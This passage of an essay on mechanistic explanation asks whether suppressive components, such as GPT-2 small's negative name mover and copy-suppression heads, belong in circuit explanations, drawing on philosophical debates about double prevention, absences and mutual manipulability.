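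A more realistic example of double prevention is a brain circuit that controls movement. In the neurobiologist Jonathan Mink's account, which Woodward discusses, a structure called the substantia nigra constantly inhibits the triggers for familiar movements, such as raising an arm. To start a movement, the cortex excites a small part of another structure, the striatum. This part selectively inhibits the substantia nigra, which frees the trigger for that one movement. The account, which Woodward's source describes as greatly simplified, also explains two disorders. If the striatum degenerates, it cannot lift the inhibition on any of the triggers, and the patient has difficulty moving. If the substantia nigra degenerates, it stops inhibiting many triggers at once, and opposing muscles contract together.

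Woodward points out that neuroscientists cannot learn what neural connections do from anatomy alone. The physical connections have to exist, but neuroscientists learned what they do from lesions and from recordings made during different tasks. For Woodward, a description of a mechanism consists entirely of difference-making information, arranged in space and time. In much the same way, circuit researchers cannot tell what an edge between attention heads does just from knowing that it exists.

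Craver, one of the three philosophers behind the original definition, also moved in this direction. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright quotes a passage from Craver's 2007 book that treats "activity" as a "filler-term" covering productive behaviours such as opening, omissions "such as occur in cases of inhibition", and preventions such as blocking. This definition makes the second premise false. However, it does not explain why an omission counts as an activity, and Craver relies on Woodward's theory of interventions for that. Cartwright doubts that all activities share a feature that makes them causal, and does not regard this as a problem.

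Cartwright also describes a case that the intervention test can miss. X might raise Y by one route and lower it by another, with the two effects canceling. Changing X then leaves Y unchanged, so X does not appear to cause Y. But someone who wants to keep Y low needs to know about both routes, because the lowering route might weaken. The same problem would arise with a suppressor that exactly cancels another component's contribution, and a researcher could find it only by intervening on one of the routes separately.

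The lac operon may not suit the difference-making view as well as Woodward thinks. Fagan's *Interventionist Omissions* argues that François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model of the operon differs in significant ways from what Woodward's theory would lead one to expect of an explanation, and concludes that mechanistic explanations can have noncausal aspects. This conclusion does not rescue the objection, because if parts of a mechanistic explanation need not be causes, showing that absences cause nothing is not enough to exclude them.

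### Leaving the work to what is present

Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, defend something close to the second premise without relying on conserved quantities. They think of causation as the exercise of powers, each of which pushes towards some outcome with some strength, like a vector. What happens is the result of all the powers acting together. In a healthy plant, the power of fresh water to replace moisture balances the air's power to draw it out. When nobody waters the plant, the water's power is gone and the others remain. On their view, the plant dies because of these remaining powers, chiefly the drying power of the air, and the absence of water is not a cause of its death.

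Mumford and Anjum use an example from David Lewis to argue that double prevention is not causation. Billiard balls 1 and 2 collide, which stops ball 1 from hitting ball 3 and knocking it off course, so ball 3 goes on to hit ball 4. Lewis, who analysed causation as dependence, counted the first collision as a cause of the second. Mumford and Anjum reply that nothing connects the two collisions, which could be hundreds of miles apart if the objects were aircraft. If an obstacle had stood between ball 1 and the path of ball 3, both collisions would have been exactly the same, but the second would not have depended on the first. They find it hard to believe that an obstacle which nothing touches could determine whether one event caused another.

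Mumford and Anjum's account fits the sums inside a neural network rather well. When x is 1 and y is 0, the gate's total input is 1 − 0, and all of it comes from x. Like Dowe, they deny that absences are causes but accept that absences can explain. They say it is useful to mention a missing factor when the context makes it relevant, such as water that used to be there, and that a lack of poison can explain why one person survived when the neighbours died.

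Other philosophers think that absences can be causes. Clarke, in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists*, accepts a theory of powers but rejects Mumford and Anjum's conclusion. Clarke opens with a 2017 newspaper report on famine in Africa and Yemen, which gave a lack of money for aid as one reason people were starving. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* disputes the idea that an absence is nothing. It treats the gardener's omission as a higher-level property, defined by its causal role and dependent on more fundamental things that are present. Any theory that accepts absences as causes also has to avoid accepting too many. A popular solution is to count only absences that violate a norm, but Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, argues that mechanisms of double prevention are counterexamples to it.

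### Preventers that have already started

Skow holds that double prevention is sometimes causation. In an example of Hall's, a bomber is flying to its target, and an enemy fighter is about to receive orders to shoot it down. The fighter's engine malfunctions, the fighter explodes, and the bomber destroys the target. The malfunction prevented the fighter from preventing the bombing, but few people would say that it caused the target to explode. Yet pulling a gun's trigger clearly causes the gun to fire, and philosophers have drawn the same diagram for both cases.

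Skow distinguishes these cases by whether the preventer had already started. The sear had been holding back the spring for as long as the gun was cocked, and the trigger interrupted it. The fighter had not yet done anything to the bomber, so the malfunction blocked the fighter from starting. Skow argues that only interrupting double prevention is causation. The lac operon is a case of interrupting, because the repressor was holding back transcription when allolactose arrived. By the same test, the magnesium ion's departure is a cause of the calcium's entry if the ion was obstructing an otherwise open channel.

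Skow uses the distinction to answer three arguments that double prevention is never causation:

- Hall argued that causes act locally, through a series of neighbouring events, while the malfunction can be far from the bomber. Skow replies that something that is actually holding a process back has to be in contact with it, as the sear is with the spring.
- Hall also argued that double prevention would make causation intransitive. Suppose Billy runs to catch a branch that is falling on a bottle, trips on the way, and the bottle breaks. The running caused the trip, and the trip prevented the rescue, but the running did not cause the bottle to break. Skow replies that such cases arise only when the preventer never gets started.
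- Dowe and others argued that double prevention runs through an omission, and that omissions cannot be causes. Skow replies that when the trigger moves the sear, the sear stops pushing. Stopping is a change, and so a positive event, whereas merely not pushing is an omission.

The last reply bears most directly on the production argument, because it identifies an event where there seemed to be a gap. It also competes with Woodward's suggestion that people judge double prevention to be causal when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive many changes in the circumstances. In Skow's counterexample, two pillars lean against each other, and Suzy pushes one away so that the other falls. If the room had been very slightly warmer or cooler, someone else would have pushed the pillar if Suzy had not. The dependence of the fall on Suzy's push is therefore very unstable, but the push still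 seems to cause the fall.

Skow's distinction is less convincing when the same mechanism runs for a long time. If a bacterium lives in lactose, allolactose can inactivate newly made repressor proteins before they reach the operator. These repressors never start to prevent anything, so under Skow's distinction inactivating them would count as blocking and not as a cause of transcription. The molecules and their chemistry are the same as in a bacterium that has just been exposed to lactose. Biologists would probably describe both cases with one mechanism, and it would be odd if allolactose caused transcription only at the beginning.

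### Failure, weakening and strengthening

Benjamin Barros proposed in 2013 that absences belong to explanations of why a mechanism fails. As Mebius presents the proposal, one compares the failed mechanism with a working one, which serves as the baseline. A device for striking matches works in ordinary air but does not light the match in pure nitrogen, and the absence of oxygen explains the failure. Oxygen is a background condition, but the absent thing can also be a part of the mechanism, as when a gun fails because it lacks a spring. In each case the absence explains how the failed mechanism differs from the working one, and the working mechanism still consists entirely of things that are present.

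Mebius objects that absences seldom stop a biological mechanism and more often weaken it. In type 2 diabetes, for example, the body produces too little insulin. This is much more common than type 1, in which Mebius says the body produces none. An absence can also strengthen a mechanism. Serotonin reuptake inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for depression, interfere with the system that removes serotonin from the gap between nerve cells, so more serotonin stays there and the signal to the next cell becomes stronger. Mebius infers that working and failing are the ends of a continuous scale, and asks at what point a weakened mechanism becomes a different one. For example, if a normal heart rate is 60 to 100 beats a minute, a rate of 101 is not obviously a malfunction.

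The point about degrees is right, but most of these cases are shortages, not absences. A patient with too little insulin still has some, and it acts on the body in the ordinary physical way. The drug makes the molecules that remove serotonin less effective but leaves them in place. A defender of the production argument can accept all of this, because in each case something is still present to act. The NMDA channel is a better counterexample to Barros. It has to lose its magnesium to do its normal job, so the absence is a stage in how the mechanism works.

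### A suppressor and what it silences

None of these arguments gives a reason to leave suppressors out of a circuit, because a suppressor is present and active. It corresponds to a repressor protein bound to the operator, and Machamer and colleagues use binding as an example of an activity when they illustrate their definition. They also allow "a repressed or activated state" as the end point of a mechanism. When a suppressor in a network lowers another component's activation from 3 to 1, both values are positive, and the explanation includes no absence.

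Dowe's version of the second premise, applied literally, would exclude excitation as well as inhibition from neural networks. Artificial neurons pass on only numbers, and since they are not physical objects in contact, the sign of a weight does not determine whether energy passes between them. Woodward notes that even for real nervous systems, mechanism has to be defined more broadly than energy transfer. If researchers adopt a broader idea of production for networks, in which a component produces whatever its output contributes to a later sum, inhibition counts as production just as excitation does.

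The disagreement begins when a suppressor silences its target completely and something further depends on the silence. *The Absent Relata Problem* finds no general difficulty in counting preventers as causes, but observes that what they bring about is a non-occurrence, so if they have effects, some effects are negative. Suppose that component A suppresses B, and B suppresses C:

b = ReLU(1 − a), c = ReLU(x − 2b)

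Let x be 1. If a is 0, then b is 1 and c is 0. If a is 1, then b is 0 and c is 1. A therefore makes a difference to whether C is active, but when C is active, all of its input comes from x and none from B. On Woodward's account, A is a cause of C's activity because changing A changes C. For Mumford and Anjum, only x is a cause. Dowe would presumably call A a quasi-cause.

By Skow's test, A is not a cause of C's activity in such a network. The network computes b once per input, so if a is 1, B is never active during that run, and A has blocked it from starting to hold C back. A nerve cell that silenced another cell in mid-firing would count as a cause. The result might change if B had been active on the previous token of a text and A switched it off on the next, but the network computes b anew for each token, so it is unclear whether B would be stopping or merely failing to start. A component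 in a transformer can also undo suppression that has already happened, by cancelling what an earlier suppressor wrote into the residual stream. Even a strict defender of production could count that component as a cause, because it adds something of its own to the stream.

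## Attention heads that lower the probability of an answer

GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect object task contains two kinds of suppression, with opposite effects on the answer. Of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, four make later heads attend less to the repeated name, which helps the model choose the correct name. Two others lower the correct name's logit. Later experiments explain most of what one of these two heads does on ordinary text, where it improves the model's predictions on average.

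### From the repeated name to the answer

Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. For the sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", the circuit works as follows:

1. At "went", two Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding word was "John".
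2. At the second "John", three Duplicate Token Heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John", and four Induction Heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) attend to "went". Both groups write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
3. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and pass this signal on. The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.
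4. Three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logits of the names they attend to. Because of the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, they attend mostly to "Mary".
5. Two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend mostly to "Mary", but lower its logit.

The other eight are backup heads, which take over the copying when researchers remove the Name Mover Heads.

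Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along paths that skip all other heads. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. They then looked for heads that affect the Name Mover Heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the S-Inhibition Heads. In another round, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

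When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from all four S-Inhibition Heads at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads therefore suppress attention to "John", which leaves more for "Mary", and they affect the logit of "John" only through this change in attention.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two pieces of information, namely which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and copied the heads' outputs into the run on the original sentence. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for example, reverses the information about position but leaves the repeated name the same. The resulting logit difference is close to

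2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore matters more than the name. With both reversed, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Removing all four heads from the circuit leaves a logit difference of only 0.24. An explanation of why the model answers "Mary" therefore has to include these heads, even though they work by suppression.

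### Two heads that write against the right name

Wang and colleagues also used the weights to calculate how a Name Mover Head affects the logit of a name it attends to. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the matrix that maps the head's input to its output, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit is among the five highest. All three Name Mover Heads score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. For 10.7 and 11.10, the researchers calculated the same score with the sign of the matrix reversed. This negative copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so the two heads strongly lower the logit of almost any name they attend to.

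In path patching, replacing the outputs of these two heads increased the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Because the task is to avoid repeating "John", one might expect a suppressing head to lower the logit of "John", but if these heads lowered "John" more than "Mary", replacing their outputs would have reduced the difference. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, also report that head 10.7 attends to the indirect object's name and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer.

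With everything outside the circuit ablated, its logit difference is about 3.10. Removing both negative heads raises this to 4.07, but removing only 10.7 raises it to just 3.27, and removing only 11.10 to 3.13. This is probably partly because 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 has not already done so, an effect McDougall and colleagues found on other text. Removing only one head at a time could easily underestimate how much the pair suppresses.

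Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident. Training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so slightly lower confidence can reduce the average loss, even when a prediction is probably right. They also found that the same heads lower the logit of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads' function is not specific to names or indirect objects.

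### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what head 10.7 does across OpenWebText, a large collection of web text that resembles GPT-2's training data. They call its main function copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and suppresses the prediction, which leaves "war" as the most likely continuation. Without the head, the model predicts "love and love".

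This mechanism explains why head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" in the indirect object task. The Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", and the name occurs earlier in the sentence. This suppression requires no information about indirect objects or whether the prediction is correct. The same mechanism also accounts for "anti-induction" heads, which other researchers had described separately. In a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, such a head lowers the logit of "Obama". McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both behaviours and found that heads which suppress the right name in the indirect object task also tend to suppress repeated sequences.

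One test of the explanation used the 5% of predictions that removing head 10.7 damages most. In a sample of these, 80% were cases of copy suppression, meaning that the suppressed token was among the model's ten most likely predictions before head 10.7 acted, was one of the two earlier tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The head's weights provide further evidence, since they can be used to calculate which logits the head will lower when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", and there is little reason for earlier layers to copy these. On real text, when the head attends strongly to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most in 78% of cases.

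McDougall and colleagues also calculated where the head attends when the model is about to predict a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it attends most to an occurrence of the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict tokens, so this result might only show that the head matches similar vectors. To check, they repeated the calculation with the token as the current token instead of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to what the model is predicting and not merely to the current token.

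### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of head 10.7's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. They kept what the head reads from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token being attended to. They then compared the model's predictions before and after with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If D₁ is the divergence after this partial ablation and D₂ the divergence after ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output, the share explained is

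1 − D₁/D₂

which comes to 76.9%. Among the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, the share is 88.1%.

Copy suppression accounts for 82% of head 10.7's average effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but only 45% when increases and decreases in the loss cannot cancel out. Parts of the procedure used to measure this also preserve more than half the effect of many other heads. A high percentage is therefore weaker evidence of copy suppression than it looks, although head 10.7 has the highest.

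McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression explains what head 10.7 does more fully than how it detects that the model is predicting a token. The obvious signal is the component of the residual stream that directly raises the token's logit. When they let only this component determine where the head attends, they recovered just 25% of the head's effect. A more elaborate version recovered 61%.

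Copy suppression also makes the model better calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, tokens given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most of the model's heads make it more so. The head lowers the average loss on web text even though it makes individual predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. In the indirect object task, the prediction that earlier heads copy is nearly always correct, so experiments on that task mostly show the head making predictions worse.

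McDougall and colleagues suggest that training might produce such heads because they counteract crude copying by earlier heads, with better calibration as a side effect.

### When the suppressed name is the wrong one

In other models, similar heads sometimes suppress "John". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family. They found one negative mover head, 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, just as 10.7 does. But 19.1 attends to the second "John", so it improves the logit difference and, despite its name, is not a negative component in this task. It had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head. Mostly different heads feed its queries, which may be why it attends to a different name from the mover heads that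 copy.

The same model can contain heads that suppress the right answer and heads that suppress a wrong one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, summarise an earlier analysis of Pythia-160M that found two copy-suppressing heads. Head 9.5 lowers the probability of the right name, and head 8.9 lowers that of the wrong one. But such labels may not hold beyond the task that produced them. Haklay and colleagues checked another head from the same analysis, which researchers had labelled a previous token head, on 150 ordinary texts. It gave the most attention to the preceding token in only 42% of them.

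*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows attention heads that help through suppression over the course of training in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each fully trained model, the researchers picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. All three heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. Their suppression develops late in training, after a phase in which the models do worse than chance. When performance is lowest in that phase, components that write the repeated name are already hurting it.

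This order fits the suggestion that suppressing heads form to counteract crude copying. But it is only indirect evidence about head 10.7, because a method that selects the most helpful head cannot pick one that lowers the probability of the right answer.

### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the same heads in a task about colours. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answers with one of the three colours, but it is right only 49.6% of the time.

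Of the most important heads in the colour circuit, 78% are also in the circuit for indirect objects, but the colour circuit contains only 22% of the components in a circuit for completing a range of years. Many of the same mover heads copy the answer in both the name and colour tasks. In the name task, inhibition heads direct the mover heads away from one of the names. The colour task instead uses "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the object in the question and direct the mover heads towards a colour.

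The three inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they did not distinguish right colours from wrong ones. Replacing their outputs slightly improved the logit difference. Head 19.1 was nearly inactive, putting less than 5% of its attention on the colours and most of it on the first token. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question refers to reaches the inhibition heads too late, since the content gatherers are in the same or neighbouring layers.

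They then forced all four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised the model's accuracy to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%. Changing all four heads introduced no new mistakes.

To do this, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the experiment does not show that the model could reach 93.7% by itself. The gain from head 19.1 is unsurprising, because a head that lowers whatever it attends to will lower two wrong colours when directed at them. The gain from the inhibition heads is more informative, because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in a task where the model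 normally makes little use of it. A list of the heads that help with the colour task would omit this connection, even though using it could greatly change the answer.

### Suppressing a true statement

Head 10.7 suppresses copying, so it can help a model avoid repeating a false statement from its prompt. Suppose the prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then begins the same sentence again. The model can either copy "Indonesian" or answer "English". An earlier study by Ortu and colleagues suggested that certain heads make the true answer more likely by suppressing the false word. If so, these heads might selectively suppress false statements.

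Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. In GPT-2, they strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10 by multiplying the heads' attention to the false word. Multiplying it by 10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000 prompts. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect.

They then replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one. A head that suppresses only falsehoods should have little effect on the answers to these prompts, whereas a head that suppresses copying in general should make the model less likely to repeat the true word. Both models gave the true answer less often as the researchers strengthened the heads. With attention multiplied by 10, they gave it less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B often continued with "the" or "also" instead.

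Another comparison suggests that the GPT-2 heads do not supply facts either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the right answer. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. In many cases, then, suppressing the false word just lets the model copy a different word from the prompt.

These experiments push the heads well beyond their usual strength, and multiplying the attention by 100 makes GPT-2 give neither answer most of the time. The results are therefore better evidence of what the heads suppress than of how much they normally suppress it. But they are consistent with McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights, which didn't involve strengthening the heads. Suppression by head 10.7 can make an answer more or less accurate, depending on whether the text it keeps the model from copying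 is false or true.

### Suppression neurons and larger models

Neurons can also suppress tokens. McDougall and colleagues mention two 2023 studies that found suppression neurons. Bills and colleagues used automated explanations, and Voita and colleagues used manual analysis. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze identified from weights alone could have a similar effect, since they weaken a direction already present in the residual stream. Like head 10.7, such a neuron would act against a prediction that earlier layers had made. But a neuron works on one position at a time, so it cannot look back for an earlier occurrence of the token as an attention head can.

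MLP layers can also favour some answers over others. Given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17__, GPT-2 small should fill the blank with a number above 32. According to Haklay and colleagues' summary of the known circuit, four MLP layers raise the probabilities of later years and suppress those of earlier ones. These probabilities don't show whether the layers directly lower the logits of the earlier years, because raising the logits of the later years would also make the earlier ones less probable.

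The division between heads that promote an answer and heads that suppress it is less clear in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but with much weaker effects than in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object task, the Llama heads did not divide into positive and negative ones. The researchers think larger models may spread the same function over more heads, or perform the task in another way. In a blog post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing add that no head they examined in larger models was as clean an example as head 10.7.

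Campregher and colleagues also found that the effect of some heads in Pythia-6.9B depends on the topic. Head 24.5 favours the false word from the prompt when the answer is a place, but the fact when it is a language. Its average effect across all prompts is close to zero, so a researcher looking only at the average would probably overlook it. In GPT-2, the most influential heads favour the same side whatever the topic, although their strength varies. If large models generally resemble Pythia-6.9B in this respect, a head may count as a suppressor only for certain kinds of input. None of these studies of attention heads examined a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so they do not show how heads suppress answers in today's most capable models.

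## Whether a suppressor is part of the mechanism or a condition on it

Suppressors are present and active, so even philosophers who exclude absences from mechanisms can include suppressors. It does not follow that an explanation is incomplete without them. That takes a further argument:

1. A complete mechanistic explanation names every component that makes a relevant difference to the phenomenon.
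2. Some suppressors make a relevant difference to the phenomenon.
3. Therefore a complete explanation names those suppressors.

The first premise comes from Craver's 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote the book's standard that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components. The word "only" means that researchers cannot list everything just to be safe. The second premise depends on what makes a component relevant.

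### Changing the part and changing the whole

Under Craver's mutual manipulability test, a component is relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the component. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich) illustrates this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Removing a certain touch-sensitive neuron stops the worm from backing away, and tapping the worm's head makes the neuron fire as the worm reverses.

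A component can be active during a behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person performs a mental task, but Craver argues that this rise is not part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not prevent the performance. An attention head could likewise respond to the names in a sentence without affecting the model's answer.

If the phenomenon is the size of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, its Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) meet both conditions of mutual manipulability. Removing them increases the logit difference, which satisfies the first condition because any change counts, whether an increase or a decrease. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads attend more to a name when the Name Mover Heads copy it, so the negative heads' activity also changes as the model performs the task, which satisfies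 the second.

### What critics say about the test

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that half of the test cannot be carried out. The behaviour of a whole consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour without directly changing some part. For example, a model cannot switch from "Mary" to "John" while all its activations stay the same. But Craver relies on Woodward's theory of interventions, which requires a change to the whole that affects the part only through the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the test either implies that no component is ever relevant or makes parthood a form of causation. Mechanists had wanted to distinguish the two, since a thing does not cause what it is part of.

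Craver and colleagues reply by treating the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output. An experimenter can then change the input and measure the component, or change the component and measure the output, and no intervention has to act on the whole at once. Their revised test consists of three experiments:

- Blocking: the experimenter supplies the input but prevents the component's activity, and the output changes or fails to appear.
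- Stimulation: the experimenter activates the component directly, and the output appears.
- Activation: the experimenter supplies the input, and the component becomes active as the output appears.

The component's activity must also be of the same kind and in a similar range each time. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. The two firing patterns differ, so the results do not establish that the neuron's normal firing is part of the mechanism. For the same reason, multiplying an attention head's attention by 10 or 100, as in the experiments on false statements, might not establish that the head's normal activity is part of the mechanism.

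The stimulation experiment separates suppressors that help with a task from components that work against it. The S-Inhibition Heads pass, because replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with the names reversed makes the model prefer the other name. The negative heads fail if the phenomenon is the preference for the right name, because more activity from them reduces that preference. Failing does not exclude them from the mechanism, because Craver and colleagues say that passing is sufficient but not necessary for being a part. They also say that any adequate account of mechanisms must allow for inhibition.

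They also discuss Wesley Salmon's reply to Hans Reichenbach, who had proposed that an event lies causally between a cause and an effect only if it makes the effect more probable. Salmon gave the example of a ball that goes into the goal off the referee's head. Hitting the referee made a goal less likely, but it was still a step in how this goal came about. The referee is an imperfect analogy for head 10.7, because the ball reached the goal by way of the referee. Head 10.7 lies between the input and the final logit of "Mary", but none of the support for "Mary" passes through it.

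Baumgartner and Casini think the revised test no longer serves its original purpose. If failing the test never shows that a component is irrelevant, researchers cannot use it to check that an explanation contains only relevant components. They also construct a case in which a component passes although the input never affects the output through it. The component responds to the input in one set of background conditions and affects the output only in others. Each experiment succeeds when run in the right conditions, but both links never work in the same conditions. This could happen when researchers identify a circuit by averaging over many sentences, if a head responds to names in some sentences and affects the answer only in others. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

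*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban, 2026) argues that the revised test removes the incoherence but reduces being part of a mechanism to causal mediation, which means carrying some of a cause's influence to its effect. This is a loss for philosophers who wanted a distinct part-whole relation, but circuit researchers lose little. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, so their experiments already measure mediation.

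### Parts and background conditions

Someone might accept that the negative heads affect the output but call them background conditions, like the oxygen a match needs to light. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle between the pedals in place, and without it pedalling does not move the bicycle. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as part of the mechanism, even though pedalling does not change it and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating it.

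Baumgartner and Casini reply that the bracket is not causally between pedalling and moving, because pedalling has no effect on it. If such standing conditions count as parts, so do gravity and moderate temperatures. Craver and colleagues cannot easily exclude these by counting only conditions inside the bicycle, because they no longer define a phenomenon as the behaviour of a particular object.

Circuit researchers also treat some components as background. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers while tracing their circuit. In initial tests, GPT-2 small still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the later ones. The MLP layers are therefore necessary as a group, although the circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the layers' exact role for later work, so it is unclear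 whether these layers carry information about the names or provide support more like the bracket's.

Unlike the bracket, the negative heads act differently depending on the input. If the sentence names "Anna" instead of "Mary", they lower the logit of "Anna". They also respond to the Name Mover Heads, so a researcher who changes those heads cannot assume that the suppression stays fixed.

In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward (2013) makes the intervention test relative to background conditions, so X can cause Y in one background but not in another. A researcher can therefore treat the negative heads as background and still accurately describe how the Name Mover Heads affect the answer. But the numbers in that description will hold only while the negative heads behave as they did in the experiment.

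### How the phenomenon decides membership

Craver and colleagues say that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, such as a worm's backing away from a touch, rather than a mechanism of the worm as such. By the same reasoning, the question of whether head 10.7 is part of "the mechanism" has no answer until someone specifies what the mechanism is supposed to explain.

A car's brakes work in the same way. Suppose a car is going downhill at 50 kilometres an hour with the brakes partly on. The brakes help explain why it is going at 50 and not at 70, although they work against its motion and do not help explain why it is moving at all. Any account of how drivers control their speed must include them.

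GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. An explanation of why the right name wins can therefore differ from an explanation of how probable it is. The effect of the negative heads varies accordingly:

| Phenomenon | Effect of the negative heads |
|---|---|
| Which of the two names has the higher logit | They rarely change it |
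| How much higher the right name's logit is | They reduce the difference |
| The probabilities of all possible next tokens | They help produce these probabilities |
| Low average loss on web text | Head 10.7 helps achieve it |

If the phenomenon is only which name the model prefers, the heads resemble the blood flow in Craver's example, because they respond during the task but make almost no difference to the result. An explanation can then omit them. If the phenomenon is how strongly the model prefers that name, the heads belong in the explanation as an opposing influence. If the phenomenon is the whole set of probabilities, saying that the heads work against it is misleading, because the lower probability of "Mary" is part of what has to be explained.

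This makes membership relative to a question, but not arbitrary. Experiments can determine whether the heads make a difference to a chosen phenomenon, but not which phenomenon to choose. Williams and colleagues argue that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of the behaviour, and that the description should cover unexpected behaviour in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown as well as success on a benchmark. A researcher who follows their advice has more reason to study the negative heads than one who defines the phenomenon as getting the name right.

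However, if researchers choose the broadest phenomenon, the full set of token probabilities, every component that shifts any token's probability makes some difference to it. An explanation that included all of these components might cover most of the model rather than a small circuit. Researchers can ignore effects below some threshold, but Craver's definition of relevance does not provide one.

### Direction-selective cells in the retina

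Another proposal is that inhibition constrains a system from outside rather than being one of its components. Anderson, who writes on the philosophy of neuroscience, bases this on cells in the retina that respond to motion in a particular direction. Each branch of a starburst amacrine cell responds most strongly to motion from the cell's centre towards the branch's tip. The cells that excite the branch have little or no preference for a direction, and inhibition from neighbouring starburst cells helps make it selective. Anderson argues that the branch is the system that selects a direction, although much of the mechanism responsible lies outside it.

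The case is clearer for the ganglion cells that receive signals from the starburst cells. Each starburst branch inhibits ganglion cells that prefer the opposite direction to its own, which removes their response to motion opposite to their preferred direction. Eliminating the starburst cells makes the ganglion cells lose their direction selectivity. According to Anderson, a ganglion cell and the mechanism that makes it selective share at most one part, the synapse where the inhibition arrives.

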